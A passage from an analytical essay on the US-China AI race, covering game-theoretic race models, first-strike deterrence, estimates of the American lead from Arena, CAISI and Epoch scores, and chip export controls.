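The leader's safety is *d*/*e*, capped at 1, because the follower would gain by overtaking a leader any safer than that. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety.

| Gap in ability (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

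In the last case, the follower could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to about 0.6, for a payoff of 0.6. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The follower gains nothing from a more dangerous race, so the leader can be careful even though the race is close.

In the model, the most dangerous race is a close one between enemies. This supports the critics, because a policy that makes the two countries more hostile raises the risk even if the gap stays the same. But advocates of innovation-first policy can also use the model to argue that a bigger American lead would make the world safer, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution.

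How the leader gets ahead matters, though, because the gap *d* is a gap in ability. More electricity, better researchers and more chips would widen it, and chip controls might widen it by holding China back. A team that speeds up by dropping precautions such as safety tests has the same ability as before and has chosen a lower *s*. The model therefore supports parts of innovation-first policy, such as faster permits for power stations, but not the parts that remove safety requirements.

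Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance decides each team's ability. If the largest possible difference in ability helps a team as much as abandoning all precautions, and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's abilities and 75% for three. If ability counts twice as much, the two-team risk falls to about 42%, because teams gain less by cutting corners.

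In this case, more competitors make the race more dangerous, and a national lead over China doesn't end the competition among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes could never build a frontier model, but the real race clearly has more than two teams.

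If neither of the two teams knows anyone's ability, including its own, the average risk falls from 67% to 50%. Teams that know they are close cut safety sharply to stay in front, but without that information they have to settle on a moderate level of safety.

Nobody has measured *d* or *e* for the United States and China, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety slows development, as does *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and take longer over each step. This assumption creates a problem for Abiri, who says both that safety rules cause little delay and that racing pushes developers to neglect safety. If safety took no time, a developer in a hurry would have no reason to skip it. Abiri could answer that companies exaggerate the delay, or that only some precautions are slow, but he would then have to say which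 precautions a government can require without falling behind.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance (ability minus safety) and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. Cutting corners gains a team very little when *m* is low, because research is so unpredictable. At high values of *m*, a small advantage nearly guarantees a win, and the race is usually more dangerous.

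When rivals learn each other's abilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive. Public comparisons of American and Chinese models might therefore reduce the danger, unless even a slight lead would settle the race, in which case they might increase it.

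They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. This weakens the hope that an American lead will bring safety, because Chinese developers in second place will still build and release powerful models. The United States could test its own systems thoroughly and still be harmed by someone else's accident.

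*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

In this model, a gap is sometimes more dangerous than a tie. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest. A follower that is only moderately hostile also waits, and the danger rises when it catches up, much as in the 2013 model. But a follower that hates losing and is just capable enough to win by gambling will use its technology before the technology is safe. Catching up would make this follower more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less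 risk. Stafford and colleagues compare such a follower to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

A bigger lead doesn't always make the race safer. A small American lead over a capable and hostile China might be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead. Advocates can reply that this is a reason to get much further ahead, and a very large lead is safe in the model. But the United States would have to pass through the dangerous range of smaller leads to get there. Stafford and colleagues add that if secrets become hard to keep, a state with a temporary advantage has reason to take greater risks while the advantage lasts.

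They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, states hold back when each use of the most powerful version of the technology has a slightly more than 20% chance of causing a disaster. Once research lowers that chance to just below 17%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further improvements bring the risk down again. When enmity is high, states are already inclined to use dangerous technology, so making it safer is more likely to help.

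A country could also use its lead to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. When the prize for winning is large, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the leader is neither too close to the follower nor too far ahead.

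*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, states keep racing however large the possible catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe hurts a country equally whoever causes it, so a country that is sure its rival will go ahead sees little protection in holding back. Warnings about the danger would then do little to slow either side unless each had some assurance that the other would hold back too. The result depends on both sides believing that coming second would be intolerable.

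### Why a rival might attack first

A follower in these models can speed up, wait or give up, but a real state could also try to stop the leader by force. Suppose Chinese leaders believe that an American laboratory is about to build a system that will leave China permanently at America's mercy. The United States could promise not to abuse its position, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was that powerful, so China's chance to act would be before the system was finished.

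In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and both states know it, each has a powerful reason to stop the other from getting there. The more convincing the case for a decisive lead, the greater the danger of war before either state gains one. Katzke and Futerman also expect the race to raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and to threaten democracy in the winning country by concentrating power in a few people.

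Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma. They think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would most like neither to build superintelligence, and each races only if it expects the other to. If they are right, reliable ways to check what the other side is doing could be enough to stop the race. Checking would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still prefer to race while the other held back. Which game it is depends on whether each government would rather win alone or have nobody win. A government would rather nobody won if it thinks the winner will probably face a war or lose control of its own AI. But the race will continue if even one government expects a safe victory and so prefers to win.

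In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no state will try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it can expect rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage would start with spying and cyberattacks and might end with physical attacks on data centres. The three call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They still want the United States to compete in AI and make more of its own chips, but they object to a secret dash for permanent superiority because rivals would probably notice it and respond.

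History gives some reason to doubt that such threats would be credible between great powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb in 1949, or China in 1964. An attack on American data centres would risk war with a nuclear power and might set the project back by only a few months, so Chinese leaders would have to be very sure that they were about to lose everything before ordering one.

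Rival governments might also misjudge how close the United States is to a breakthrough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a delay between when a company's AI gains a capability and when outsiders can observe it, during which a foreign government has to guess what the AI can do. Abiri warns that rivals may act on rumours of a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

The danger of a first strike depends on what the two governments think they are racing for. No state would bomb a data centre because foreign companies were buying American cloud services, so the risk of a strike is a weak argument against Sacks, who measures victory by market share. It is a much stronger argument against Aschenbrenner, who hopes for a lead that no rival can ever close. But Chinese leaders have to judge American intentions from public statements, such as Trump's promise of unchallenged dominance. An administration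 that mainly wants to sell chips and software therefore has little to gain from language that suggests it wants a lead China might go to war to prevent.

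## How large the American lead is and how it is measured

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported in April 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", as quoted by the website Tech Jacks Solutions. But on 1 May, CAISI, the American government's testing body, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited both Stanford's finding and an estimate from David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, that the American lead was six to nine months.

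Stanford's figure is based on how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, and CAISI's on how often models complete difficult tasks. Only CAISI measured the lead in months. This matters for Abiri's claim that leads don't last, because he relied on the same kind of percentage as Stanford rather than a measure of time.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

*U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives the numbers behind the Stanford claim. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points on Arena, the voting website that Abiri also used, and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the Chinese model's score as 1,464, which is 39 points lower.

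Arena turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

With a difference of 39 points, people preferred the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

The 2.7% lead is not meaningful as a percentage, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56% of the time, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would instead raise the lead to 8.4%. Abiri's figures for the lead's fall from 9.3% to 1.7% have the same problem.

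Stanford's series doesn't show the gap closing either. Caixin reports that DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025, which Heffernan gives as five points, or a 51% win rate for the American model. By these figures, the American lead grew over the next thirteen months. This is weak evidence of growth, however, because Abiri puts the February 2025 gap at 1.7%, and the difference between the two February figures is more than half as large as the change.

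A vote also measures only whether a person liked an answer. Most people ask chatbots for things that any recent model can do, such as writing a letter or a recipe, so tone and layout may decide the vote. Near-parity on such requests matters to a company that sells a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that a model can find a flaw in a large program or carry out a day's research.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

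CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate how able students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

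*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))),

where *θ* is the ability of the model and *δ* the difficulty of the task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI's software looks for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the results together, with equal weight for each of the five fields.

CAISI then converts the abilities to an Elo-like scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. CAISI describes 200 points as a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). By that rule, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek's. The threefold figure is rounded; on the exact Elo scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds, they are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

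So if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. But if a task is so easy that GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should still manage 88%. The same difference in ability looks large on hard tasks and small on easy ones, and the individual results follow this pattern:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
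| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

Anyone can download GPQA-Diamond, so its questions may be in models' training data. CAISI has not published PortBench, its own test. The gap is 6 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and 34 on PortBench. Part of that difference may come from DeepSeek having trained on the public questions. But the tests also differ in other ways. Scores on GPQA-Diamond are already around 90%, which leaves little room for improvement, while PortBench requires long stretches of programming. CAISI would need a public and a private version of the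 same test to separate the effect of training on the questions from the effect of these other differences.

CAISI converted scores to months by finding an older American model that scored about the same as DeepSeek's. That model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, its model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated American lead over this one model by about six months.

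### Epoch's record since 2023

CAISI's estimate covers one Chinese model at one date. Epoch AI, a research institute, has a longer record based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. The method resembles CAISI's, but Epoch estimates each benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. The slope is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

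Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Arena's users have sometimes rated a Chinese model as highly as the best American one, but no Chinese developer has held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Later scores extend the comparison into 2026. Epoch AI listed the scores as of 1 September 2026 and the American models that had set a new record. A Chinese model's score usually falls between two of these records, so the United States must have reached that level between the release dates of those two American models. The gaps in the table are based on those dates.

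| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Last American record it beat | First American record it missed | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 5.0–6.4 |
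| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 deserved much of the attention it got in January 2025, because it came closer to the American frontier than any later model in the table. The gap then widened to about seven months by November and narrowed again through the first half of 2026.

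The same scores can be used to check CAISI's estimate of eight months. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, between o3-pro and GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 to 10.5 months behind, fairly close to CAISI's estimate. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that model was only five to six and a half months behind on Epoch's scale. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. If Epoch's scores are right, Kimi K2.6 was more capable, and CAISI's estimate overstated China's lag that spring by two months or more.

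Epoch revises its scores as it adds results. Its earlier edition gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, and the September edition gives it 146.5. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that revision equals about a month and a half of progress. Some American scores also rose, and the gap changes less than either score, but a one-month difference between two readings of the gap still means very little.

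### Kimi K3 and the two kinds of gap

Kimi K3 revived talk of China catching up with the United States. The day after its release, it ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used Kimi K3 to separate two questions that people often confuse.

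The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Epoch's score for Kimi K3 is 157.3, just under halfway from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro, so an American developer had probably reached that level by about the middle of February. That makes the gap roughly five months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, however, and on its trend line for American models those two values correspond to gaps of about seven months and three. (The analyst, who had to work from a provisional score of 155.5, arrived at nearly the same central figure.)

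The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best American score was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, a little over five points above K3's. If Chinese developers also gained 14 points a year, they would reach 162.5 in about four and a half months, in late November 2026. At 10 points a year, it would take them more than six months.

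The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal when leader and follower improve at the same steady pace, but they differ when the pace changes. A follower that loses access to chips may be five months behind by the backward measure and still need a year to reach the leader's current level, and nobody will see that difference in today's scores. Policymakers care about the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast.

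scaling01 made such a forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Extending the trend of Chinese scores, the analyst expected a Chinese model to match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range from late December to mid-June. Both inputs were rough. The analyst converted the Mythos score, about 161, from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Epoch later scored Kimi K3 almost two points higher than the provisional figure. The true date could easily be earlier than the forecast.

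The choice of index affects the estimated lead in months as much as in percentages, even for the same model in the same week. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier, so the backward-looking gap was less than two months. scaling01 prefers the ECI because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. Chinese developers have concentrated on these areas. The narrower Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide for a business choosing a programming assistant, but Epoch's broader index is preferable for measuring general capability.

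### Reasons to distrust the measurements

CAISI has a conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, and those controls are easier to defend if China is visibly behind. In its first report on DeepSeek, published in 2025 under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. PortBench's secrecy keeps developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

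Although CAISI is part of the US government, its 2026 evaluation reports a finding in DeepSeek's favor. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The best reason to believe CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek trails is that Epoch, which is independent of the government, places the same model slightly further behind.

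A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on material that resembles the benchmark, with little effect on anything else. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work. None tests cybersecurity or biology, and they include little serious mathematics. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 well behind in cyberattack skills (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

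Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter review of a model that Zhipu released in August, describes the practice as standard across much of the industry, not only in China, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks they are losing. If all developers do this equally, their scores are too high but the gap between them is about right. The measured gap understates the American lead only if Chinese developers do it more. Interconnects thinks GLM-5.3 probably has a narrower range of abilities than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that they might, but this is a reviewer's judgement and nobody has quantified it.

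Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. American evaluators test mostly in English, so their results may understate Chinese models' abilities by missing some of what Chinese developers do best.

Outsiders can't test a model before its release, so public scores date its capabilities from then, even though the developer has had the model for some time. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If that version was as good as the later one, American developers were already well past the level in February that Kimi K3 reached in July.

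Counting models before their public release changes the backward-looking gap little, because GPT-5.4 Pro, which was public, passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos. It changes the forward-looking gap more, since Chinese developers have further to go than the public models suggest. scaling01 also thinks that American companies spend longer on safety tests, which could add about another month to the real difference between the laboratories. But Chinese developers hold models back too. Zhipu delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Correcting the gap properly would require knowing the delays on both sides, which neither country's companies publish.

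Most rankings compare each developer's best score, regardless of cost. On the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 a task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A buyer with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer the Chinese model. By contrast, scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 does more computation than American models to reach a given answer, so a country short of chips could run fewer copies of it. A low price doesn't show that a model uses less computation, because the price also reflects the seller's margin. The ECI doesn't account for either price or the computation needed per answer.

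### The latest readings

The evidence that the gap is still closing comes mainly from Bloomberg Intelligence, which tracks scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models had trailed US models by 10% to 15% over the previous year, then by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October the gap was 3%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

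These percentages mean more than Arena's do, because a score of zero on LiveBench means a model got nothing right. But they shrink as both sides approach 100, as on GPQA-Diamond, because there is less room for a difference. DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's. Only three of the 15 models in LiveBench's ranking were Chinese, and the Bloomberg analysts themselves warn that such rankings change quickly.

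Of the estimates given in months, the lowest is from Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), he says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. He gives no method. In Epoch's record, the lag since 2023 has never exceeded 14 months, so he probably overstates the earlier gap and therefore how much it has narrowed.

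Most other estimates from late 2026 are longer:

| Source | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November | 6–9 |
| Epoch, as reported by Tom's Hardware | November | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | December | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | December | 6–7 |

Epoch's estimate of the gap compares Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *China’s AI runs on American chips* (from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity) and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology) give almost the same number. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because people who estimate the gap tend to start from Epoch's index, and four estimates based on the same scores are not independent.

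Tom's Hardware goes further and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and American companies make distillation harder. It cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points in late November and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, a gap of 18 points. In August the best Chinese models were only three points behind Claude Opus 5. Most of the increase must come from a change in Artificial Analysis's method between the two dates, which the article mentions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had 60 points in August, and Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse. The leaders did release stronger models that autumn, which may explain some of the increase.

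The article also starts from a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, but that estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. Epoch AI similarly puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Comparing that four-month gap with a later estimate of six or seven months for China would suggest a widening that may not have happened.

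Part of the difference between July and December comes from when the gap was measured. The gap is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, and it grows daily until the next one. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when Moonshot released it. On 1 September it was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's list, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2, but the United States had passed its level six and a half months earlier. American developers kept improving their models in the meantime, and by mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

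The American lead has roughly held. It narrowed from about seven months to about five in the first half of 2026, but by the end of the year it was back to between six and seven, close to the average since 2023. Because each score is uncertain, even that movement may be mostly noise. The simple projection from July had a Chinese model matching Claude Fable 5 by late November. That seems to have been too optimistic about China, since in December 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos "within months".

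Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, even as commentators have kept describing China as catching up. She attributes that perception to the lasting shock of DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The measurements support her main point. For about three years American developers have stayed in front, and Chinese developers have matched each advance after roughly half a year. This pattern fits poorly with Abiri's argument, which needs the lead to disappear, and with the expectation of Cruz and Aschenbrenner that an early advantage will grow.

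## What sustains the lead and what erodes it

The American lead has stayed at roughly half a year, even though American developers have several times as many chips as Chinese developers and about ten times the revenue. Those advantages should widen the lead each year. Chinese developers keep pace because matching a capability takes far fewer resources than developing it first, and because some of the American work reaches them.

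### Chips, money and researchers

The largest American advantage is in compute. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, put American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives nearly the same ratio, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

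The gap looks wider when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates the computing power they can use.

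The US leads China by even more in AI revenue than in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Wang adds that the Chinese firms sell in an economy with weak consumer spending and high unemployment.

American companies can also raise far more from investors, as shown by the private-investment figures Abiri cites. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to a vendor's blog post, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

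*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla alone. It attributes the difference partly to Chinese industrial policy, which subsidises whole sectors, attracting many competitors and driving down profits. But it warns that American investment depends on investors continuing to expect enormous gains from AI. A fall in share prices could shrink the American building programme even if no Chinese developer had come closer to catching up.

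Comparisons of talent depend on whether one counts all researchers or only the best. Wang thinks China has more researchers, and *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists talent among China's strengths. TIME credits the United States with the larger share of top talent. These claims can all be true because many leading Chinese researchers work in American laboratories. Stricter visa rules could therefore reduce the American advantage, which depends partly on immigration.

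### China's advantage in electricity

China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than double the American total and nearly a third of the world's, according to CSIS. Wang counts 39 nuclear power plants under construction in China and none in the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 democracies and their partners across eight layers of the AI industry. It puts China ahead in energy, raw materials and connected devices, and behind in chips, cloud services and applications. It rates models a tie, which fits the votes on Arena better than it fits the test results from Epoch or CAISI.

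China's surplus electricity has not closed the gap because the country doesn't have enough chips to use it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If China could buy or make many more chips, it could power them quickly, and its surplus electricity would start to help narrow the gap.

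American companies, by contrast, can get chips but often have to wait for power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that the time it takes to get power affects returns more than energy prices or taxes do. Projects lose most while waiting for permits and grid connections, which supports the case for faster permitting.

### Chip controls since 2022

The American government first restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded each time by designing a weaker chip within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these chips, the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The 2023 rules covered the H800, so Nvidia replaced it with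 the H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which left the company with billions of dollars in unsold stock. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The same thing happened with the more powerful H200. Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, and a rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Reports in March said Beijing had approved imports (PC Gamer, *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*,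 2026). But when Washington cleared sales to ten large Chinese companies in May, the deals stalled while the buyers waited for their own government's permission (Forkast).

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration has never agreed to sell Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China.

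Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips. American rules from October 2023 stopped sellers from exporting chips to a third country "for" a Chinese company, but did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

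BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, issued a rule against this practice in mid-November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian importers.

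The limit is low enough to matter for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to do that many, and about seven years to match the estimate for GPT-5. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. It could still rent small amounts in many separate places, but that would be more useful for serving customers than for training.

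The rule took effect on 19 November, but it may not last in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover selling computing time, and had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new chip curbs among the strains on US-China relations.

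### Whether the controls slow China

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips China can make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, very generously assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia makes more and faster chips each year.

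Epoch AI similarly estimated less than 4% for 2026. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and the controls restrict imports. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

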